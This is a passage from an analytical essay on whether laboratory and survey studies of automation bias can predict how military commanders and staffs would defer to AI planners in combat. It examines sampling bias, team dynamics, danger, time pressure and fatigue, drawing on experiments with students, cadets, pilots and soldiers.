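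Counting only approvals would have made this look like growing deference and missed the interruptions. Whether the new habit is safe depends on the task. A strike can't be undone, whereas a programmer can stop an agent and undo its work, and a staff officer can do the same with a draft plan.

The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* attributes the increase to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

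Some users admit to getting careless. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission prompts, sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, and giving up on logs and reasoning traces because there was too much to read. These self-reports can't establish how often this happens, but the behavior is hard to explain as a response to better software.

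Reviewing code resembles staff work in that a person sees a long series of machine-made proposals, most of them plausible, and has to decide how much effort to spend on each. But the differences mostly make the programmer's job easier. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and they seldom face an opponent who is trying to fool the agent that wrote it. Their reviews can also wait. In Yu's data, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, and many commanders could not wait that long.

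Longer studies in other fields have produced less uniform results. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) summarizes a field study of logistics professionals, who came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognized its imperfections. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a three-wave survey of AI users in which ratings of the technology's reliability rose, but views on when its use was acceptable fluctuated. Both findings concern attitudes, which can change while checking stays the same, as the Berlin students showed.

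*An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (2015) describes an older, shorter exercise that is the closest match to a headquarters. Military and civilian planners used computer models to plan an international intervention. They relied less on the tools' support staff over time, which suggests that they were learning to use the software. Their trust ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, which the paper presents as a sign that they neither overtrusted nor distrusted the models. But a middling rating cannot establish that, because even moderate trust would have been too much if the models were usually wrong.

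### Fatigue and unaided skill

A study with rested participants does not necessarily understate deference, because tired people may check an aid's advice more carefully. In another of the Berlin laboratory's experiments with the spacecraft simulation, 16 students received the aid's first wrong diagnosis during the day, and 16 received it at night after more than 20 hours awake. Seven of the daytime students accepted it, compared with one of the tired students. The tired students looked at more of the necessary readings, perhaps because they knew they were impaired and tried to compensate. This extra checking came with slower reactions on a secondary task. But one sleepless night in a laboratory is very different from weeks of broken sleep in a command post, where an officer may be unable to make that extra effort.

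Long use of AI could also erode the skill officers need to judge a plan, or to write one when the software fails. The evidence on this is thin, since the longer studies that *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* reviews mostly examine whether people rely on AI appropriately rather than whether they can still reason well without it. One partial exception is a study of chess players, whose improvement depended on how they chose to engage with the AI's feedback.

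The Berlin laboratory did test people after taking their aid away. Students whose aid had both diagnosed and repaired faults did not get better at controlling the system by hand, while students with less automated aids improved about as much as those who had worked without one. Diagnostic skill did not suffer in any group. But the students had used the aids for only a few hours, just after learning to do the whole job by hand. An officer who has spent a year approving an AI planner's courses of action may not have written one unaided in that time.

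## Who takes part, and whether volunteers can stand in for commanders

Much of the evidence on how people treat automated advice comes from engineering students, West Point cadets and air battle managers. An army wants to know how a commander would treat it, such as a general with 25 years of service and a large staff. The people who take part in a study may differ from those who don't, and someone working alone may treat advice differently from a command team.

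### From serving commanders to a dataset

Selection begins before anyone volunteers, when someone decides which units to invite. Units that are deployed or short of staff are rarely available. A program office will probably prefer a unit whose commander likes new technology, and such a commander may put the unit forward anyway. The 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven, so the way its staff use the system may be a poor guide to how a corps that received it last month would use it.

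Within a unit, officers who find software interesting are more likely to sign up. Career incentives could encourage or discourage participation. A major might join because a general favors the project, or stay away because two weeks in a simulator won't help with promotion. A superior can prevent this self-selection by ordering everyone to take part, but officers may then use the software the way they think the superior wants. Participants who dislike the software or have the most other work are probably the first to drop out.

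Kahn and colleagues recruited West Point cadets from an international relations course that every cadet must take, so a cadet's field of study did not affect the invitation. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points for a survey that took about 12 minutes. Of those cadets, 236, or 44.6 percent, finished it. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets they surveyed as a representative cross-section. The description is fair for the cadets they invited, but those who will spend 12 minutes on so small a reward may also be the ones who check advice carefully.

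Cadets who finished followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with an adjusted rate of 18.2 percent for the public. By a rough calculation, the 293 of 529 cadets who did not finish would have needed a rate of about 26 percent, more than three times their classmates' rate, to bring the cadets' overall rate up to the public's. Missing cadets could therefore account for some of the gap, but are unlikely to account for all of it.

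### How volunteering can bias the estimate

Suppose that 30 percent of an army's officers volunteer for a study of an AI planner. The volunteers accept wrong advice 20 percent of the time, and the rest would accept it 40 percent of the time. The true rate for all officers is:

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%

The researchers see only the volunteers, so they report 20 percent. If the two rates are reversed, the true rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%, and the researchers report 40 percent. Both cases are plausible, because officers who like software may know where it fails, or may like it too much to look for its failures.

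The error is 14 percentage points in both cases. It equals the share of officers who did not volunteer (0.7) multiplied by the difference between the two groups (20 points). The number of volunteers does not affect it. If the volunteers in the first case made 1,000 independent decisions about wrong advice, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 17.5 to 22.5 percent, well below the true rate of 34 percent. A larger study would narrow the interval around 20 percent.

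An aircraft identification experiment in nine countries gives some reason to expect errors in both directions. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each country. The samples were representative of all adults in seven of the countries and of urban adults in China and Russia. This was the experiment that Kahn and colleagues later repeated at West Point. Participants had only seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, and the experiment measured their choices as well as their attitudes.

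Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After adjusting for other traits, they estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after advice from an AI 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. These rates measure reliance rather than error, because a person who changes an answer may be correcting a mistake.

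If officers follow the same curve, a study would understate reliance if its volunteers were AI experts and most of the army knew a little about AI, and overstate it if its volunteers knew a little and most of the army knew almost nothing. Researchers therefore can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low if they know only that their volunteers are more interested in AI than other officers are.

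### When reweighting helps

Researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups it underrepresents. Suppose captains accept wrong advice 20 percent of the time and colonels 40 percent. The two ranks are equally common in the group of interest, but 80 percent of the volunteers are captains. The raw average is 24 percent. Weighting the ranks equally raises it to 30 percent, which is correct as long as the volunteers from each rank behave like others of that rank.

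Now suppose that enthusiasm for technology makes officers volunteer, and that within each rank the volunteers accept 20 percent of wrong advice while the others would accept 40 percent. The captains and colonels in the study would then both accept 20 percent, so weighting by rank could not produce the true figure of 34 percent. Weighting by enthusiasm could work if the researchers had measured it across the whole army and if some unenthusiastic officers had taken part, because their answers would need more weight.

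Using the public to represent the military raised a similar problem. Horowitz and Kahn had argued that the public was a reasonable proxy, partly because they saw no reason to expect people who identify aircraft in real operations to perform this task differently. Their West Point study with a third researcher cast doubt on that. The gap between cadets and the public remained after the researchers matched the groups on age and education and adjusted for traits including sex, background in AI, attitudes toward AI and accuracy in the practice rounds, where the cadets had scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent.

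None of the traits used in the adjustment predicted the error to a statistically significant degree. Weighting the public's results to match the cadets on those traits would therefore probably have given a rate much closer to the public's 18 percent than to the cadets' 8 percent. The difference might be due to military training, a stronger motive to do well, or the three years between the surveys. Nationality may also matter, since the public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from an American academy.

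The public was a good proxy for cadets on a different error, rejecting correct AI advice. Cadets did so in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. But cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the matched public sample barely responded to the difference. An army that relied on that sample might have concluded that telling users about testing has no effect.

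### Surveys of officers and cadets

Cadets may not command a division for decades. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are more like today's commanders. Most were between 36 and 55, and the military will draw its generals and admirals from officers like them. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died.

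Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans shared control with the AI and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, when civilian deaths were highest. Whether an adversary had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

These results concern attitudes. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers made no such decision and received no advice from an AI. Many of the descriptions also sounded more like weapons or sensors than planners, since they specified a ground, air or space platform and sometimes a strike mission. The survey is good evidence of which features senior officers say they value, but it doesn't measure how often they accept bad plans.

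The sample was also small. In Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko reported nearly 100 high-quality responses and called them a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. Each officer rated nine descriptions, giving more than 800 ratings. The repeated ratings help in comparing descriptions, but help much less in estimating how trusting officers are in general. If half the variation in ratings came from differences between officers, 900 ratings from 100 officers would estimate average trust about as precisely as one rating each from 180 officers. Collecting more ratings from the same officers also provides no information about those who did not respond.

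Lushenko used an attention check and completion times to identify careless respondents, which is good practice in an opinion survey. In a study of deference, however, dropping careless participants could create a new bias, because an officer who clicks through a questionnaire without reading it may well approve a planner's recommendations in the same way.

Lushenko repeated the survey in November 2023 with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. A researcher who used these cadets to represent senior officers would have overestimated the officers' trust. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which Lushenko wrote with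 the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. Kahn and colleagues, citing this line of work, describe military respondents as trusting AI in theory but conservative about its proper use and oversight.

Senior officers may also use technology they distrust. In the Army War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders present AI as game-changing. If he is right, an officer might express doubts in an anonymous survey and then accept a planner's recommendations in front of a general.

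### Whether students misled researchers about pilots

Aviation research tests more directly whether students can stand in for professionals, because some of the same researchers studied both groups and recorded what they did. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, evidently describes the same experiment. The participants were 80 undergraduates fulfilling a course requirement, which probably made them less self-selected than ordinary volunteers.

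The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half of the students had an automated aid. It handled 88 events correctly, failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events that it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or about 65 percent. Only one followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six. Yet the aid improved their total score to 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The 1999 abstract states that people without the aid performed better, but in the NASA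 figures they did so only on the events that the aid got wrong.

*Automation Bias*, published by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues a year before that article, reported a study of professional pilots who flew modern aircraft with computerized cockpits. The study used simulated flights in which the pilots could make errors of both omission and commission. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false alert from the cockpit computer. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such an alert was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

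The student results correctly indicated that people act on wrong automated advice, and pilots did so too despite their professional training and experience. But the students' 65 percent would have been a poor prediction of how many pilots would shut down the engine. The difference in rates does not show that pilots are more deferential than students, because the two tasks were very different. A possible engine fire is far more urgent than a gauge drifting into the red, and a pilot may reasonably prefer shutting down a healthy engine to leaving a burning one running.

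Both groups were more skeptical in their answers than in their actions. The students guessed that about 82 percent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 percent, yet they followed most of the wrong ones. Someone who had only surveyed the pilots' opinions would have expected few of them to shut down an engine because of an alert alone. So the skepticism of Lushenko's officers is also weak evidence that they would check a planner's work.

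### Individuals and command teams

Kahn's cadets each decided alone, but a commander usually sees a planner's recommendation after several officers have reviewed it. Suppose that three staff officers review a bad plan in turn, and that each would catch the flaw 60 percent of the time when working alone. An experiment on individuals would find that they miss 40 percent of bad plans. The team's miss rate depends on how the officers work together:

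- If they check independently and always speak up, the plan gets past all three with probability 0.4³, or about 6 percent.
- If an officer who spots the flaw stays silent half the time, perhaps because a superior has praised the plan, each officer stops it only 30 percent of the time. It then gets through with probability 0.7³, or about 34 percent.
- If each officer assumes that the others have checked, and so catches the flaw only 10 percent of the time, the plan gets through with probability 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

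The same three people could therefore form a team that is much safer or much more dangerous than one officer, and testing them separately would not show which.

Staff work also changes the mix of errors that reach the commander. Suppose a planner produces ten bad plans, eight with obvious flaws and two with subtle ones. In an experiment, a commander who saw all ten might reject the eight obvious ones and miss the other two. In a headquarters, the staff might remove those eight first, and the commander would then miss both of the remaining plans. The headquarters would still have stopped eight of the ten, but the commander would have caught none of them.

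Skitka's NASA report compares students working alone with students in two-person crews, and also tests training and prompts to verify the automation. That work and a parallel study of professional pilots found that automation bias persisted in crews, even after explicit training to verify the automation's actions, so a second person in the cockpit is evidently not a reliable safeguard. Training students about the bias itself did reduce their errors of omission. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed problems automatically shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists.

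A headquarters differs from a cockpit in ways that could make a false alert easier or harder to catch. Two pilots read mostly the same instruments, so a false alert can mislead both. A division staff has dozens of people with separate sources, and its commander can call other commanders, as Bell did before Red's attack in 2002. But a captain on that staff may have to contradict a colonel and then rely on the colonel to pass the objection on. A researcher who recruits whole units can preserve these relationships, but volunteers assembled for an afternoon may never have had to disagree with one another.

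Standing orders can matter as much as rank. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures might require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and suggest studying this through team experiments in the laboratory. An army could test all its officers individually and find them careful, yet its headquarters might still approve bad plans because the procedure had no step where anyone was expected to object.

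## What changes when no one is in danger

Even if an army tested whole headquarters, with their ranks and standing orders intact, it would still be testing them in safety. In an exercise, no enemy is trying to kill the staff, they have no real deaths to answer for, and they usually face less time pressure and exhaustion than in war. Each of these four differences could plausibly make officers defer to AI more or less in war, so war being harder is not enough reason to assume they would defer more.

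| Condition | Why it might raise deference | Why it might lower deference |
|---|---|---|
| Personal danger | Fear narrows attention, so an officer may overlook evidence against the advice | An officer whose own life depends on a plan has more reason to check it |
| Responsibility for deaths | Following a machine lets an officer share the blame | An officer who must live with the result may insist on deciding alone |
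| Severe time pressure | Accepting advice is usually quicker than checking it | An officer with no time to consider advice may stick with a first instinct |
| Exhaustion | Checking takes effort that a tired officer may not have | An officer who feels impaired may check more carefully to compensate |

### An evacuation with artificial smoke

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, describes how researchers tried to make an emergency feel real while a robot gave advice. Each of the 26 participants first followed the robot to a conference room. It guided half of them badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot and had it enter the wrong room and circle twice before it reached the right one. While the participants sat behind a closed door, the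 researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. They could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform badly minutes before. With a sample of only 13, the true rate could be as low as about 79 percent, but even then most people would follow a robot they had just seen fail.

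The team also tried more obvious failures. Several people saw the robot stop moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. According to Georgia Tech, 42 volunteers took part in all, most of them college students.

Some of the same researchers had seen very different behavior in simulation. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports experiments they submitted for publication a year before the evacuation study appeared. People recruited online moved through a maze-like virtual office and chose before each of two rounds whether to use a guide robot. When the robot performed badly in the first round, self-reported trust fell by 53 percent. Self-reported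 trust also correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot.

The smoke may explain the contrast, but the two studies also differed in other ways. The online participants chose before a round began, whereas the people in the building chose with an alarm sounding and a robot pointing the way. The virtual robot had failed at the same job it was about to repeat, while the real one had failed to find a conference room. People may have assumed that an emergency robot would be better at emergencies.

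The researchers had also picked failures for the maze that people would notice. In a pilot test, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. People in simulations can evidently defer for a long time if they don't realize anything is wrong. All 26 people in the building faced the smoke, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without it.

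The participants may also have assumed that the experimenters had made the building safe, and someone who believed both routes were safe had nothing to lose by following the robot. Robinette's team considered this explanation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. They also suggested that young students might be unusually trusting of technology, that participants were being polite, or that they thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

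Some people stopped following the robot when it made errors during the emergency itself, which counts partly against this objection because it suggests that not everyone was going along regardless. But a person who has guessed that the fire is a drill might follow a robot to a plausible exit and still refuse to enter a dark room full of furniture. The 100 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would follow such a robot in a real fire. Officers in an exercise also know that a bad plan will kill nobody, so exercises might overstate how much they would defer to AI in combat.

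### Soldiers who trusted the Army to keep them safe

The US Army had run into the same difficulty in the 1950s. Psychologists at the Human Resources Research Office, an Army contractor, wanted to recreate combat stress in California so they could train soldiers to cope with it. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) described three attempts that failed.

In the first, soldiers marched 12 miles and then, with little sleep, fought through a mock village, defended a foxhole while small charges of TNT exploded about ten yards away, and jumped from a tower in a harness. The psychologists found no sign of stress. In the second, soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead. Most reported excitement and enjoyment. In the third, one group endured three days and nights of harassment with little sleep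 and cold rations, while a control group played cards and relaxed. The groups performed equally well on tests, and the card players tended to be more upset.

Every visiting observer had found the rope bridge course realistic, but the psychologists concluded that soldiers generally did not believe the Army would expose them to real harm outside combat. An exercise can therefore look realistic to observers without making the participants feel they are in danger.

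The team then switched from imitating combat to staging accidents. In one experiment, a soldier sat alone at a radio post in a canyon, supposedly to report passing aircraft. He heard over the radio that artillery shells were landing outside their target area, and hidden charges began to explode nearby. His transmitter seemed to fail. The command post told him that it had lost track of his position and that he had to repair the radio before a helicopter could find him.

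Ten of the 29 men in this situation abandoned their posts and ran. None of the 40 men in the control groups did, though they had to repair the same radio, either to continue the maneuver or to get food and water. If the explosions had made no difference, the chance that all ten men who ran would come from the first group would be about one in 17,000.

Among the men who stayed, average repair times were about the same as in the control groups, but the times varied more on three of the four measures. Danger may have made some men faster and others slower. The psychologists also asked the men to pick a word for how they felt, and scored the words from 1 to 11, with higher scores for worse feelings. The men under apparent shelling averaged 8.2 and the controls 7.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking the men how they felt would not, on its own, have revealed the effect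 that made a third of them run.

Berkun's team later published a fuller account in the monograph *Experimental studies of psychological stress in man* (1962). None of these soldiers had a decision aid, so the experiments cannot show whether fear would have made them defer to one. But the soldiers' behavior is evidence that people can act very differently once they stop believing someone is protecting them, which is a reason for caution about any finding from an exercise everyone knows is safe.

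### Responsibility for deaths

In another staged accident, the soldier himself was never in danger. He connected some wires, threw a switch as instructed and heard an explosion in the canyon below. A voice on the intercom asked whether he had done the wiring right, then said that a man was badly hurt and told the soldier to phone for help. The phone did not work. The 28 men who went through this were slower at the repair tasks than men who thought they were taking a test.

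Many of the men had trouble following the written repair instructions and skipped major steps. One could not remove a panel because it was screwed down, and did not think of using the screwdriver on the shelf beside him. Another persuaded himself that the messages were meant for someone else and did nothing. Feeling responsible for an injury evidently made these men worse at using guidance, whether or not it made them more willing to accept it. An officer in the same state might want to follow a planner's recommendation and still misread it.

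In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants simulated responsibility for killing, along with advice from a machine. They showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that participants could not avoid blame by refusing to fire.

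Participants then completed 12 rounds. In each, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds apiece, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed. Its answers were random, although the participants did not know this. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

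| | 135 students, in person | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

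When the robot disagreed, the online group was right less often than if it had tossed a coin. The robot disagreed in only half the rounds, and people almost never changed their answers in the others, so the loss of accuracy over the whole session was about half the loss shown in the table, roughly 9 points for the students and 12 for the online group.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues describe them as dramatically disposed to overtrust it. But the participants had little chance to discover how bad its advice was. Nobody told them which answers were right, and their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 percent. Someone who feels close to guessing would expect even a perfect robot to disagree about half the time. Participants also couldn't look at the symbol again, because it had vanished from the screen. An officer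 who doubts a planner's target can usually recheck the imagery or call someone. The reversal rates are therefore better evidence of what people do when they cannot check advice than of how often they would skip an available check.

The experiment also does not show how much the thought of killing affected deference, since no group did the same task with nothing at stake. One hint that it had an effect is that participants were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. If officers share that reluctance, they may defer less when an aid recommends a strike than when it recommends holding fire. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real military target identification and was not particularly stressful, and they call for studies of people with military, police or emergency medical experience.

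People may also treat a machine's moral advice differently from its factual advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants advised by a robot often questioned its moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. But these are written explanations, and someone who has deferred to the robot can easily supply a reason afterwards. An officer could also reject a machine's advice on how many civilian deaths are acceptable but still rely on its count of the civilians in a building.

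### Time pressure

Time pressure is easier to study because researchers can put a clock on the screen without frightening anyone. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. They measured overreliance by how often people gave the AI's answer when it was inferior or wrong.

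In an experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles, some with timers on the screen and others without. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, overreliance was 41 percent without timers and 59 percent with them. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, overreliance was 36 percent without timers and 44 percent with them, an increase Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal.

Some of the extra reliance was probably sensible. People working without the AI averaged 0.66 when untimed and 0.51 when timed, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the best medicine. People who saw the advice with the puzzle averaged 0.77 and 0.74. The AI improved scores more under time pressure, even though people in a hurry accepted more of its bad advice.

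In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the timers did not significantly increase overreliance. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working quickly without one, which made the two kinds of block more alike and may explain the result. A staff that has spent a week making rushed decisions might similarly keep hurrying on a quiet day, and an exercise with a rested staff and a light schedule would not reveal this.

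Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) tested AI advice in pathology and reports that average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from zero to one. That measure includes reliance on both good and bad advice, so the rise does not necessarily mean more errors. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarize, shortened two stages of the decision separately. Giving people less time to study a problem before their first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it.

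Cao's and Swaroop's results would be consistent if people in a hurry tend to keep their first answer. That answer is the machine's when its advice comes first, and their own when they must commit to one before seeing the advice. In a headquarters where the AI planner drafts the first course of action, a hurried staff would then tend to accept that draft. If the staff sketched its own plan first, it would tend to keep that plan, even when the AI planner had found a real flaw in it.

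### Memory and reasoning under strain

Some military training is harsh enough to impair people's thinking. In *Accuracy of eyewitness memory for persons encountered*, Morgan, Hazlett and colleagues (2004) studied survival school, where the stress imitates what prisoners of war have experienced. According to Innovations Report's *Eyewitness memory poor in highly intense and stressful situations*, many of the 509 active-duty personnel in the study could not identify a person who had physically confronted and threatened them for more than 30 minutes.

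The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource* (2025) reports that nearly seven in ten of those under high stress at survival school made a mistaken identification. Those who were certain were no more likely to be right than those who had doubts. Survival school may be an extreme case. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effects of High Stress on Eyewitness Memory* (Deffenbacher, Bornstein and colleagues, 2004) pooled many studies and found that high stress impaired both identification and recall, but fairly modestly on average.

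These studies measured memory, not trust in AI. They matter here because officers often check a recommendation against something they remember, such as what a patrol reported that morning. An officer who is completely confident in a false memory could reject a sound plan or approve a bad one.

Exhaustion is likely to affect the people who use decision aids most. Guidance released by the US Department of Defense (1996) warned that commanders and their command and control staff are especially likely to miss sleep in continuous operations, and that sleep loss harms decisions sooner than physical performance. Lieberman, Bathalon and colleagues (2005), in *Severe decrements in cognition function and mood induced by sleep loss*, followed 31 officers from an elite Army unit through 53 hours of simulated combat in the heat. The officers slept about three hours in total and lost an average of 4.1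 kilograms, mostly water. Their vigilance, reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning all deteriorated.

Lieberman's result differs from the Army's in the 1950s, when three days of harassment had no measurable effect on performance. Heat and dehydration may account for the difference, or the later tests may have been more sensitive. Lieberman's officers faced sleep loss, heat, thirst and hunger together, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also measured cognition, not trust in AI, and the officers received no advice from a machine.

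Poorer thinking can still lead an officer to accept more bad advice without deferring more often. In the two-roads example above, the commander who deferred 10 percent of the time accepted 19 percent of wrong advice. If exhaustion cuts that commander's unaided accuracy from 90 to 70 percent, the share of wrong advice accepted rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 percent. Even if the tired commander stopped deferring altogether, the share would be 30 percent. The sleepless students in Berlin checked more of the readings and accepted fewer wrong diagnoses, but in their task the right readings exposed the mistake. Extra checking would help much less if an officer were too tired to understand the reports.

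### Why researchers cannot simply stage the danger

Berkun's team did not ask for volunteers, because a staged accident depends on surprise and volunteers would have been a biased sample. As precautions, the psychologists used only soldiers in the Army's two highest categories of mental and physical fitness, monitored them constantly and kept medical staff nearby. A clinical psychologist explained the deception as soon as it ended, and the team interviewed the men again one or two weeks later. In the study of the supposed injury, none reported unpleasant aftereffects. But they were recent recruits talking to researchers who worked for the Army, and may not have felt free to complain.

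A research ethics board would be unlikely to approve these experiments today. American rules generally require informed consent for research and limit deception. A man who thinks he has maimed another soldier suffers real distress that he never agreed to risk, and a recruit cannot easily refuse to take part. The precautions did not remove the physical danger either, since ten frightened men ran off through rugged country while charges were exploding nearby.

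Milder deception is still possible. Robinette's volunteers knew they were in a study but not what it was about, and the university's fire safety office helped with the research. But consent brings back the problem with the rope bridges, because people who agree to join a study can assume that someone is looking after their safety. Morgan and Lieberman partly avoided this by studying hard training exercises, where the hunger and lost sleep were real, though the trainees still knew that their captors were instructors and that the course would end.

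## Whether findings from artificial settings hold in combat

Since researchers cannot put participants in real danger, most of the evidence will keep coming from experiments with students, puzzle tasks and military exercises. Some conclusions from these settings are more likely than others to hold in combat. Researchers can partly check them against combat records, mainly those of incidents in which crews using automated air defense systems shot down the wrong aircraft.

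### What an artificial study can establish

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended experiments that critics often dismiss because the participants or setting don't resemble the real world. He argued that many experimenters were testing what a theory predicts should happen in a laboratory, or showing that something can happen, however rarely, and never meant to predict the real world. He added that an artificial setting can even make a generalization more convincing.

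In the Berlin spacecraft experiments, 11 of Reichenbach's 88 students accepted a diagnostic aid's final wrong diagnosis, even though they knew the aid could fail and could look up the right information. The students were not commanders, but the result is enough to refute any belief that officers will always catch an aid's mistakes under those conditions. It is more worrying because the students were safe and no enemy was trying to deceive them.

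Mook's argument does not justify the claim, in the write-up of the invented exercise, that commanders trust the planner. That claim is a prediction about what other people would do in a war, so it matters how closely the exercise resembled one.

Psychologists have studied how well laboratory results predict results elsewhere. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared laboratory and field studies of 38 topics, including aggression, leadership and memory, and found considerable agreement. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, extended the comparison to 217 pairs of results from 82 meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies. Agreement varied widely between subfields and was strongest in industrial-organizational psychology, which studies people at work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in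 the Psych Lab*, the overall correlation between laboratory and field results drops considerably when that subfield is excluded.

In 30 of the 217 comparisons, or about 14 percent, the field effect was in the opposite direction from the laboratory effect. Most of these reversals came from social psychology. The British Psychological Society notes that social psychology laboratories report more small effects, which can change sign more easily than large ones.

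Research on decision aids resembles both fields in part. Checking an aid's diagnosis is a work task, and researchers measure how well people do it. But when a captain must contradict a colonel, the result may depend on the pressures that social psychologists study. A battle is also much less like a laboratory than an ordinary workplace is. Mitchell advised judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

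Even a perfect correlation between laboratory and field effects would not show that the effects are the same size. If every effect were exactly half as large in the field as in the laboratory, the correlation would be 1, but forecasts based on the laboratory figures would be twice as large as the actual effects.

### Direction and size

Egami and Hartman distinguish between trying to carry over the direction of an effect, which they call sign-generalization, and trying to carry over its size, which they call effect-generalization.

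In Swaroop's puzzle experiment, timers raised overreliance from 41 to 59 percent when the AI's advice appeared with the puzzle. If the direction of this effect holds in combat, a hurried headquarters would accept more bad advice than an unhurried one. If the size holds too, the increase would be 18 percentage points, so the hurried headquarters would accept about 30 of every 50 bad recommendations instead of about 20.

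Predicting the size of the effect requires much stronger assumptions. Staff officers would have to respond to pressure as the puzzle solvers did, and an approaching armored column would have to affect them as a timer does. Accepting a bad battle plan would have to be comparable to choosing the wrong medicine for an alien. Finally, the effect would have to be the same in war, or the researchers would have to measure and adjust for every feature of war that changes it. They cannot estimate the adjustment for danger from this kind of experiment, because everyone in it was safe.

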